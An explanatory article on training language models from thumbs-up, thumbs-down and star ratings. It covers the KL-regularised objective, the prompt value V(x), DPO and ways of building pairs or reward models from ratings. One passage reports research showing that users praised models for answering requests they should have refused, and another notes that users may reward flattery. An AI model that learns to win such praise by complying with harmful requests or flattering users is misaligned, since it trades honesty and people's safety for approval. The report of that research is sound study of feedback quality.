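# Training AI systems on thumbs-up, thumbs-down and star ratings

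## Why a single rating is harder to learn from than a comparison

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. The same prompt can lead to different responses because the model draws its words at random from probabilities it computes. Researchers who train such models therefore treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The model first learns to imitate large amounts of text. Developers later adjust its probabilities using people's judgements, so that it produces more of the responses people like and fewer of those they dislike.

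In relative feedback, a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In absolute feedback, a person judges one response on its own, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a number of stars, or a score. Many of the best-known training methods need comparisons, but the users of a product mostly leave ratings. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) observes that comparisons generally come from paid raters, while users can supply thumbs at a much larger scale. It adds that comparing may get harder as models improve, since a rater must then tell two strong responses apart. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one-to-five-star ratings of separate images as the more natural form of feedback for image generators.

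Ratings are plentiful, but methods designed for comparisons can't use them directly because of one unknown number per prompt. This number comes from the objective that most of these methods share.

### The objective and its solution

Suppose that a reward function r(x,y) gives a number for how good response y is for prompt x. Training could simply push the average reward as high as possible. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons: a learned reward is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. For each prompt, the policy should maximise its average reward minus β times its distance from the reference policy:

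J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It averages the log-ratio, log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over the policy's own responses. The log-ratio is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. The penalty weight β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving a given distance from the reference. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the policy barely moves when β is large, but can move far from the reference and over-optimise when β is small.

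Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces this objective to control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and credits Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Korbak and colleagues (2022) with adopting it for language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered the control theorists' results independently. Dymetman also notes that some recent work on long chains of reasoning drops the penalty. Everything below requires β > 0.

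To find the best policy, consider what happens when a sliver of probability moves from one response to another. Raising the probability of response y slightly changes J at the rate

r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β

If this rate were higher for one response than for another, shifting probability from the second to the first would improve J, and the policy would not yet be the best one. So at the optimum π* the rate must be equal for all responses. (*Learning When to Think* (2026) reaches the same condition with a Lagrange multiplier, the textbook device for maximising under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities sum to one.) The final β is the same for every response anyway. Hence the reward minus β times the log-ratio must equal a single number, which depends on the prompt and not on the response. This number is the prompt value, V(x):

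r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + V(x)

Solving for the policy gives π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / exp(V(x)/β). The probabilities have to sum to one, and that condition fixes the denominator, which goes by the name Z(x):

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), V(x) = β log Z(x)

The recipe is to multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x), called the normalising constant or partition function, is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that the reference policy would give. Computing it exactly is infeasible because the average covers every text the model could produce. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) has roughly 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.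 Rafailov and colleagues remark that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

### How a comparison removes the prompt value

Take two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, and subtract their rewards. Each reward contains the same V(x), so it drops out:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

On the right-hand side there are now only probabilities that the two models can compute for themselves. Rafailov and colleagues built Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on this subtraction. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices in which the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73 per cent of the time; a response with equal reward wins half the time. Only the difference in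 reward enters, so one can replace it with the difference in log-ratios and train the policy directly. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

DPO needs no separate reward network and no sampling of responses during training. This simplicity made it popular. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

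A thumbs-up comes without a second rating to subtract from it. It gives one equation, r(x,y) = β × log-ratio + V(x), with two unknowns, the log-ratio that training should aim for and the prompt value V(x). If a response has four stars, the policy should produce it more often than the reference policy does when V(x) is 3, but less often when V(x) is 4.5. In principle, the requirement that probabilities sum to one determines V(x), but that requirement involves every possible response to the prompt, and a log of user feedback often has a rating for only one of them.

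Comparisons don't solve every problem either, because the subtraction also removes something useful. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can reduce it by pushing the rejected response down faster than the preferred one while both become less likely. Lambert shows a real training run in which the gap widens but the preferred response's probability still drifts down. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* raises a related theoretical objection, that the DPO loss has more than one minimiser, which casts doubt on its equivalence to the original objective. DPO can still be trained without first knowing V(x).

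### The prompt value as a bar

Rearranging the equation once more shows what V(x) does:

β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − V(x)

The left side is positive exactly when the reward exceeds V(x). Bai and colleagues read this as a decision rule in which the optimal policy raises the probability of a response if its reward is above V(x) and lowers it if the reward is below. The difference between the reward and V(x), divided by β, gives the size of the change.

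It is tempting to take this bar for the average reward at the prompt. It is higher than that. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives an identity for a version of the problem in which the penalty is anchored at the policy that collected the data; with the reference policy in that role it becomes

V(x) = (average reward of the reference policy) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π*)

The KL term is never negative, so V(x) is at least the average reward, and it is strictly above the average whenever the reference policy can give responses with different rewards. A response that is slightly better than average therefore loses probability, because better responses can gain probability only if others lose it.

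Zhang and Dymetman both state a second identity: for any policy π, J(π) = V(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so V(x), the bar for an individual response, is also the best score that any policy can reach on the prompt. The identity also proves that π* is the only policy that reaches this score, which the argument about slivers of probability left open.

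Adding an amount c(x) to every rating for a prompt x, even if the amount differs between prompts, doesn't change the best policy. It multiplies every term in Z(x) and every numerator by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels, and V(x) rises by c(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove as a lemma that the policy stays the same, and they also prove that such a shift leaves all Bradley–Terry preferences unchanged. For example, if people take one star off every answer to tax questions but not off answers to cooking questions, the best policy is still the same.

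The overall level of a prompt's ratings does not affect the optimal policy, but a learner from single ratings must still estimate that level in order to subtract it. A method that fails to do so will treat the tax answers as bad and the cooking answers as good, when the ratings are only evidence of which tax answers are better than other tax answers. The optimal policy is also unaffected only when the shift is common to all responses to the prompt. In real data, a harsh user may rate one response and a generous user another, in which case the two shifts differ and the optimal policy changes with them.

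### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

With a thumbs-up worth 1 and a thumbs-down worth 0, the enormous sum in Z(x) shrinks to two terms. Let p(x) be the thumbs-up rate, the share of the reference policy's responses to prompt x that would get a thumbs-up. Those responses contribute exp(1/β) each, and the remaining share 1 − p(x) contributes exp(0) = 1. So

Z(x) = 1 − p(x) + p(x) e^(1/β)

The normalising constant now depends on a single unknown, a rate between 0 and 1. This assumes that a response always gets the same rating. If people disagree about a response and r(x,y) is the share who approve, rewards can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the formula is no longer exact.

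A prompt with only three possible responses shows all the pieces at once. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2; the first would get a thumbs-down and the other two a thumbs-up, so p = 0.5. Let β = 0.5, so that e^(1/β) = e² ≈ 7.39. Then

Z = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.2 × 7.39 ≈ 4.19

V = 0.5 × log 4.19 ≈ 0.717

Multiplying each reference probability by 1 or 7.39 and dividing by 4.19 gives the new policy probabilities of 0.119, 0.528 and 0.352. This shifts probability from the first response to the two approved ones. The approved responses keep their old ratio of three to two because they have the same rating.

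The equation for the bar holds for each response. The first has reward 0, which is 0.717 below the bar, and β times its log-ratio is 0.5 × log(0.119/0.5) ≈ −0.717. The second and third are 0.283 above the bar, and β times their log-ratio is 0.283. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.283 + 0.717 = 1, the difference between their ratings. V cancels, and DPO needs only this difference. Dropping V and setting β times the log-ratio equal to the raw rating would give target probabilities of 0.5, 2.22 and 1.48. No policy can have these probabilities, because they add up to 4.19, which is Z, instead of 1.

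The example also shows that V is the best attainable score. The unchanged reference policy has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.5. Always giving the second response gets the full reward of 1, but the penalty is 0.5 × log(1/0.3) ≈ 0.602, so the score is only 0.398. A policy that never gives the first response and keeps the two approved responses in their old proportion scores 0.653. The optimal policy still gives the first response about one time in eight and scores 0.717.

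Adding 3 to every rating makes them 3, 4 and 4. Z rises to about 1,692 and V to 3.717, but the new policy is still 0.119, 0.528 and 0.352. A rating of 3 is now below V, although a rating of 1 was above it before.

The bar moves between prompts even when all users share one scale, because some prompts are easier for the model than others. At β = 0.5:

| Thumbs-up rate p(x) | Z(x) | V(x) | Probability of an approved response changes by a factor of | Probability of a disapproved response changes by a factor of | Thumbs-up rate of the optimal policy |
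|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.247 | 4.51 | 0.61 | 0.451 |
| 0.5 | 4.19 | 0.717 | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 6.75 | 0.955 | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.985 |

On a hard prompt, where the model pleases people one time in ten (p(x) = 0.1), a thumbs-up should multiply the response's probability by 4.5. On an easy prompt, a thumbs-up should barely change the probability, and a thumbs-down is more informative. Without an estimate of p(x), a learner cannot determine from a single rating which update to make.

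Ratings have no effect when every response to a prompt would get a thumbs-up (V(x) = 1) or when none would (V(x) = 0). In both cases each reward equals V(x), and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a proof that the optimal policy is the reference policy. When no response would get a thumbs-up, training under this objective cannot introduce a good answer, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that produces a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

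The penalty weight β also affects the bars. At β = 5 the three values of V are 0.109, 0.525 and 0.909, close to the thumbs-up rates. At β = 0.1 they are 0.770, 0.931 and 0.989, and as β approaches zero they all approach 1. Dymetman shows that in this limit the policy approaches the reference policy with the disapproved responses removed and the rest scaled up, which gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4 in the three-response example. (At exactly β = 0, any mixture of approved responses scores equally well.) The differences between bars matter more when β is small, even though the bars are closer together, because the log-ratio is the distance from the bar divided by β. At β = 0.1 a thumbs-up multiplies the response's probability by almost 10 on the hard prompt and by 1.11 on the easy one.

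Anyone who wants to train on ratings has to deal with V(x) somehow, and the practical options are these:

1. Rebuild comparisons. Where the data hold several ratings for one prompt, pair a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one and use DPO. Bai and colleagues object that this discards the absolute scale and can amplify noise when scores lie close together.
2. Train a reward model, a separate network that predicts the rating of any prompt and response, and then improve the policy with reinforcement learning on responses that it has just produced, which needs no explicit value for V(x).
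3. Use one constant for all prompts. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does this, on the reading of Richemond and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues do it with a single threshold, typically the median score.
4. Learn V(x) with a second network alongside the policy, as Richemond and colleagues do in Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO).
5. Compute the constant, either from several rated responses to the same prompt or by transforming the reward so that Z(x) has a known value, which is the approach of *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025).

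## Preparing the ratings: what they measure and whether comparisons can be recovered

The equation r(x,y) = β × log-ratio + V(x) requires a reward, but a feedback log contains clicks and stars. Before choosing how to handle V(x), a developer has to decide how these ratings relate to the reward and check whether some of them can be used as comparisons.

### Three readings of a thumbs-up

On the simplest reading, the rating is the reward: 1 for a thumbs-up, 0 for a thumbs-down, or the number of stars. The two-term formula for Z(x) depends on this reading. If people disagree about a response, its reward is the share q of people who would approve of it, and one click is a noisy measurement of that share.

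A click can also be modelled as a coin flip whose log-odds are the reward. The probability of a thumbs-up is then q = σ(r), or equivalently r = log(q/(1 − q)). A response that half of all people like has a reward of 0, one that 90 per cent like has 2.2, and one that 99 per cent like has 4.6. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the second response's reward fixed at 0. In training, the policy and an estimate of V(x) together predict a thumbs-up with probability σ(β × log-ratio + V(x)), and the loss is the negative log of the probability they gave to the click that occurred.

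The choice between these readings matters most for very good and very bad responses. Suppose 99 per cent of people like one response, 90 per cent like another, and β = 0.5. If the reward is the share of people who like a response, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by 1.2. If the reward is the log-odds, it multiplies them by 121. The coin-flip reading therefore puts great weight on differences between approval rates near 0 or 1, and these differences take many clicks to estimate.

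People may instead rate a response against what they have come to expect from the model. A thumbs-up then means "better than usual", so the user has already subtracted a baseline. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward of the current policy. In the earlier three-response example, the average reward was 0.5, so the advantage was −0.5 for the bad response and 0.5 for each of the two good ones. After training, the average reward is 0.881, so the advantage is −0.881 for the bad response and 0.119 for each good one.

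If people rate in this way, a rating can only be interpreted by knowing which model the person was used to. A response that beat last year's model may be worse than what this year's model usually gives. The average rating also stops measuring progress, because advantages average zero under any policy.

The baseline that such users subtract is also lower than the prompt value, which was 0.717 in the example. This is harmless when the policy trains on responses it has just produced, because a baseline shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change the average update. But the difference matters to anyone who puts old ratings into the equation for V(x).

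### Evidence that people rate against expectations

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether a learner's past behaviour changes the ratings people give it. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid by the shortest route that avoided certain cells. After each step, the workers rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). For two rounds, one group saw a dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, a second saw one that avoided them by a roundabout route, and a third saw one that took the best route. In the last round, every dog took the roundabout route.

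Everyone rated the same first step in that round, but whether they praised or punished it on average depended on which dog they had seen before. The average rating was 9.8 among people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the roundabout dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good dog. Only the bad-dog group differed significantly from the others.

The advantage does not fit these numbers exactly. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it at least as harshly as the dog that had got worse. The researchers had told participants in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, which made the expectation unusually explicit. The experiment shows that expectations can flip the sign of a rating, but it gives little evidence of how strongly they affect chatbot users.

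MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on the finding, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It takes the human's rating f as the advantage and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

f × ∇ log π(a|s)

where s is the situation (for a language model, the prompt), a is the action (the response), and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses the same update with ratings of −1, 0 and 1, so that a rating sets the direction of the change but not its size. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant converges when the feedback equals the advantage.

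COACH differs from TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone, which treats each rating as a sample of a fixed reward function, fits a model to the ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two on a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, failed on the two that built on earlier training, and kept forgetting what it had learned.

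One case shows why. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate of how good staying was. Under COACH, any positive rating makes the action more likely. The comparison is somewhat biased towards COACH, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, a style that TAMER does not support.

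MacGlashan and colleagues point out that COACH's update also converges to a local optimum if trainers report the action value, the total future reward expected after an action, without subtracting a baseline. When the whole task is one response to one prompt, the action value is that response's reward. A developer who trains on fresh single responses therefore doesn't have to decide whether a rating is the reward or the advantage. With an old log, it is at least worth recording which version of the model produced each rated response.

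### Raters with different scales

One person's four stars may be another's three. In the simplest description, a rating is the reward plus an offset specific to the rater. The developer can cancel the offset by subtracting the ratings of two responses to the same prompt, but only if the same person rated both.

The usual correction subtracts each rater's average from all of that rater's ratings. This works if everyone rates a similar mix of responses. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are equally strict, but Ben asks harder questions, so his average is three stars and hers is four. If each gives four stars to a different answer to the same question, the correction wrongly ranks Ben's answer one star above Ana's. For a user who has left only one rating, the corrected value is always zero.

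Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, argue that raters differ in more complicated ways than an offset and a stretch of the scale can describe, and that there are often too few ratings per person to estimate either. They cite the programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it harmful. Many researchers conclude that only the order of one person's scores is usable. On that view, if two people each score a different item, their scores contain no information about which item is better.

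Wang and Shah prove otherwise. Suppose answer A is better than answer B. A lenient rater would score them 0.9 and 0.7, and a strict rater 0.3 and 0.1. Each rater scores a different answer, assigned at random. If the lenient rater gets A, the scores are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so the order is right and the gap is 0.8. If the lenient rater gets B, the scores are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so the order is wrong and the gap is 0.4. Picking the answer with the higher score is therefore right half the time, the same as guessing.

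But the gap is larger when the order is right. This holds for any two raters whose scores rise with quality, because A's two possible scores always add up to more than B's. Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scored answer with probability (1 + w(gap))/2, where w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to 1. With w(g) = g/(1 + g), this rule picks A with probability 0.72 in the lucky case and 0.36 in the unlucky one, for an average of 0.54. They prove that the rule beats guessing for every pair of scales, and that no rule without randomness can do so.

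The advantage can be tiny, and the proof requires random assignment of raters to items. A trial that randomly gives users one of two model versions meets this condition, but an ordinary log does not, because users write their own prompts.

Comparing two ratings from the same person cancels only an offset that applies equally to both responses. A preference for long answers does not cancel, because it raises the rating of the longer one. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with certain names. After DPO training, a policy that had used the signatures equally often used the favoured one with a probability of 0.96. Their correction gives each annotator a bias parameter for a declared attribute, and it removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift. With real annotators who favoured long answers, it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO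 caused. They also prove that votes determine how annotators' biases differ but not the bias they share, so if everyone prefers long answers, more votes cannot establish whether length is a bias or a part of quality.

### Scoring against comparing

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether scores contain at least as much information as comparisons, given that anyone can turn two scores into a comparison. The study used seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 participants randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

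| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors when people scored | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
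| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The tagline and relevance tasks have no correct answers, so their figures are rates of disagreement between participants. Comparing was faster and less error-prone than scoring in every task. Shah and colleagues infer that people who compare do not first score each item in their heads. The scoring column is the relevant one for a log of ratings, because pairs rebuilt from ratings contain the errors made in scoring and are worse than pairs that a person has judged side by side.

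A score can contain more information than a comparison, which gives only one bit, so the method with fewer errors per judgement may not give better estimates overall. Shah and colleagues studied the minimax error, which is the lowest worst-case error that any estimation method can guarantee. They assumed that each of d items has a true quality, that people's judgements add bell-shaped noise to it, and that the n judgements are spread evenly over the items or pairs. With scores whose noise has variance σ_c², the minimax squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. With comparisons whose noise has variance σ_o², it lies between 0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n, where κ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the items' qualities spread out relative to the noise.

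Both errors fall in proportion to d/n, so the better choice depends on the noise and not on the number of items or judgements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. But even in the most favourable case, the theorem's two constants are 0.0002 and 80, so for a huge range of noise levels it does not establish which choice is better.

Shah and colleagues repeatedly sampled five people who had scored items and five who had compared them, and estimated the true values from each group. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two error rates were close, scores did slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons recovered the ranking better in all three tasks they analysed this way. They advise collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and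 measuring the noise.

### Who clicks, and what the feedback contains

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *DRIFT* that only 1 to 3 per cent of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and that these users' opinions are often extreme. They present both claims as background, not as their own measurements. They also report that, in a set of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations where GPT-4 had labelled the users' reactions, 5 per cent contained satisfaction and 12 per cent dissatisfaction. These percentages are based on a model's judgements of what users wrote, so they don't measure how often users click a rating.

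The effect of missing ratings on training depends on how a click relates to the reward. Suppose that 80 per cent of people like a response, and that 1 per cent of satisfied users and 3 per cent of dissatisfied users click. Then 57 per cent of the logged ratings will be thumbs-up. In general, the odds in the log are the true odds times the ratio of the two click rates. If the log-odds are the reward, uneven clicking adds the same constant to the reward of every response, which does not change the optimal policy. A method that learns V(x) from the clicks will absorb this constant into V(x).

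If the share itself is the reward, the distortion is not constant. With the same click rates, a response that 95 per cent of people like gets a share of 86 per cent, so its true lead of 15 points over a response that 80 per cent like appears as 29. Either way, the comparison suffers real damage if the ratio of click rates varies between responses to the same prompt, for example because dissatisfied users mark down a short answer but leave a long one without clicking.

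Researchers have mostly studied the content of feedback through users' written reactions, such as a complaint or a thank-you in the next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but little of it was positive. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and on inspection they found that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. They warn that simply promoting praised responses and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse. When they used the content of complaints to write better responses and trained on those, results improved on short questions but not on long, complex ones.

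Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute that user feedback is too noisy to help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they asked models to revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one. Yet a language model acting as judge often preferred the revisions made without feedback. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one.

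If that is right, some earlier disappointing results reflect the judges' limitations. The evidence is weaker for real conversations than for the artificial errors the researchers also tested, because another model decided whether a problem was fixed. That model agreed poorly with human annotators on the real data (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but well on the artificial errors (0.81). On the artificial errors, feedback raised the large model's rate from 86 to 96 per cent and the small model's from 43 to 78.

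A thumbs-down contains much less information than a written complaint, so these gains don't carry over directly to clicks. In the same study, a model that screened the real feedback classified only 48 per cent of it as applicable to every user who might ask the same question. Much of the rest was personal, like a request for a vegan version of a recipe. Personal preferences like this probably explain part of the disagreement in a log of thumbs ratings, and users may also rate flattery highly.

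### Building pairs from ratings

The first practical check is to count the prompts that have two or more rated responses. The "prompt" has to include the conversation so far, because the same question can need different answers in different conversations. A button that regenerates an answer is a good source of prompts with several rated responses, and the same person often rates both answers.

If clicks are coin flips, a pair of one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down suits DPO exactly. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the two responses get a thumbs-up, and suppose that the clicks are independent. Given that exactly one response got a thumbs-up, the chance that it was the first is

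q₁(1 − q₂) / [q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) leaves the odds q/(1 − q) = e^r, so the right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards as in the model of single clicks. If a rater adds the same offset to both log-odds, it also cancels. The assumption that the two ratings are independent is doubtful, because someone who has just rejected one answer may judge the next by contrast.

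If the rating is the reward, DPO is a poor fit. The pair now shows that the rewards differ by exactly 1, but the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, with no target at which to stop. Regression supplies the target. It minimises

[ (r₁ − r₂) − β (log-ratio₁ − log-ratio₂) ]²

With β = 0.5, a four-star and a two-star response should end up with log-ratios that differ by 4. Fisch and colleagues use this loss in Distilled DPO. REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, repeats a regression of the same form over several rounds, each time drawing new responses and measuring the log-ratios relative to the latest policy instead of the original reference.

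Pairs leave out part of what the ratings contained:

- Ties. If a share p of responses would get a thumbs-up, two random responses get different ratings with probability 2p(1 − p). That is half of all pairs at p = 0.5, but only 18 per cent at p = 0.1 or 0.9. DPO has no use for the rest. Regression can keep them, as evidence that the two log-ratios should be equal.
- The size of the gap. To DPO, five stars against four is the same as five against one. Regression keeps the size, but takes on trust that a star is worth the same everywhere on the scale.
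- Prompts with one rated response. In a log of ordinary conversations these can be nearly all of them, and both methods ignore them.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, suggests that discarding the size of the gap between scores loses little. On HelpSteer3, a dataset with preferences, scores and written comments, the preferences alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and the scores added only a little. But this test favours comparisons, because the target was itself a preference.

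When a prompt's only rating is negative, a developer can generate a preferred response to complete the pair. Wang and colleagues treat the response that displeased the user as rejected and a new response from the current policy as preferred. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 491 real pairs, in which a user had disliked one response and liked its revision, and then ran two rounds of this method. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, rose from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent, with more than half of the gain coming from the real pairs. They also gave the policy the user's complaint when it generated the new response, which a bare thumbs-down would not supply. A method that built its pairs from responses that had pleased users lowered the win rate to 20.6 per cent.

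### Adding the rating gap to DPO

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine comparisons with the size of the gap. Write Δ for the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and g for the difference between their ratings. Their main method, Ratings DPO (RDPO), minimises

−log σ( βΔ − (β/β₁) g )

With g = 0 this is the DPO loss. A positive gap acts as a handicap: Δ has to be larger by g/β₁ to reach the same loss. The parameter β₁ expresses distrust of the ratings, and a large β₁ brings the method back to DPO. A second method, ML-RDPO, adds the DPO loss to the regression loss:

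−log σ(βΔ) + (g − βΔ)² / (2s²)

Here s² is the assumed variance of the noise in the rating gap. Because the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO can also use pairs that have no ratings.

The guarantee for RDPO concerns how far the trained policy's score J falls short of the best policy's. With β₁ set correctly, the shortfall is at most of the order

√( C × min{E_DPO, E_rating} )

The factor C is large when the data rarely contain the responses that a policy might often produce. E_rating is the average squared difference between the rating gaps and the true reward gaps. E_DPO is the error bound for DPO alone, which shrinks as 1/N with the number of pairs N but grows as e^(4R) with the largest possible reward R. So good ratings help, and bad ones raise the error bound by at most a constant factor. For ML-RDPO, the bound no longer grows exponentially with R if the noise in the ratings is moderate.

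In practice, setting β₁ correctly requires knowing how accurate the ratings are. The proof also assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from the same policy, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. E_rating does not shrink as data accumulate, so RDPO's theoretical benefit is greatest when there are few pairs.

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4, and measured win rates on two benchmarks. RDPO was best in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO was best in two. Methods that used only comparisons or only ratings never came first. The researchers then swapped the scores within up to 30 per cent of pairs. RDPO got worse quickly when β₁ was 1/40, but hardly changed when it was 1/10. With ratings for only half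 the pairs, ML-RDPO still beat DPO.

None of these ratings came from users, and GPT-4 has no personal offsets like those that separate Ana from Ben. Combining comparisons with ratings is also harder to justify for an ordinary log, because ML-RDPO assumes that the comparison and the rating gap are independent evidence once the prompt and responses are fixed. A comparison that a developer has derived from the ratings adds no new information.

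### Why pairing across prompts fails

With many prompts and one rating for each, it is tempting to pair a thumbs-up on one prompt with a thumbs-down on another. Subtracting the two equations gives

r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂) = β (log-ratio₁ − log-ratio₂) + V(x₁) − V(x₂)

The prompt values don't cancel because they belong to different prompts. The hard and easy prompts in the earlier table have thumbs-up rates of 0.1 and 0.9, which give V = 0.247 and 0.955 at β = 0.5. If the response to the easy prompt gets a thumbs-up and the response to the hard one gets a thumbs-down, their log-ratios should differ by 0.58. If the ratings are swapped, they should differ by 3.42. Ignoring V(x) would give a target difference of 2 in both cases. If both responses get a thumbs-up, the log-ratios should still differ, with the one for the hard prompt higher by 1.42.

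These errors don't average out over many random pairs, because thumbs-ups come mostly from easy prompts, where V(x) is high, and thumbs-downs from hard ones, where it is low. If half the prompts are easy and half are hard, V(x) averages 0.884 across thumbs-ups and 0.318 across thumbs-downs. The difference of 0.566 is more than half of the rating gap of 1, so most of the apparent difference between responses in such pairs comes from the difficulty of the prompts. Pairing only prompts with similar thumbs-up rates would reduce the error, but a developer who can estimate those rates can compute V(x) and train on each rating separately.

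## Training a reward model on ratings and then using reinforcement learning

When the ratings can't supply enough comparisons, a developer can fit a reward model to them. For a prompt x and response y, the model outputs a score s(x,y). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state into a single score. Each rated response is one training example, so a prompt with only one rating is as usable as any other.

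The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Fit the reward model to the logged ratings.
2. Pick some prompts and sample responses to them from the current policy.
3. Score each response with the reward model and subtract β times its log-ratio.
4. Change the policy so that responses with high scores become more likely and responses with low scores less likely.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

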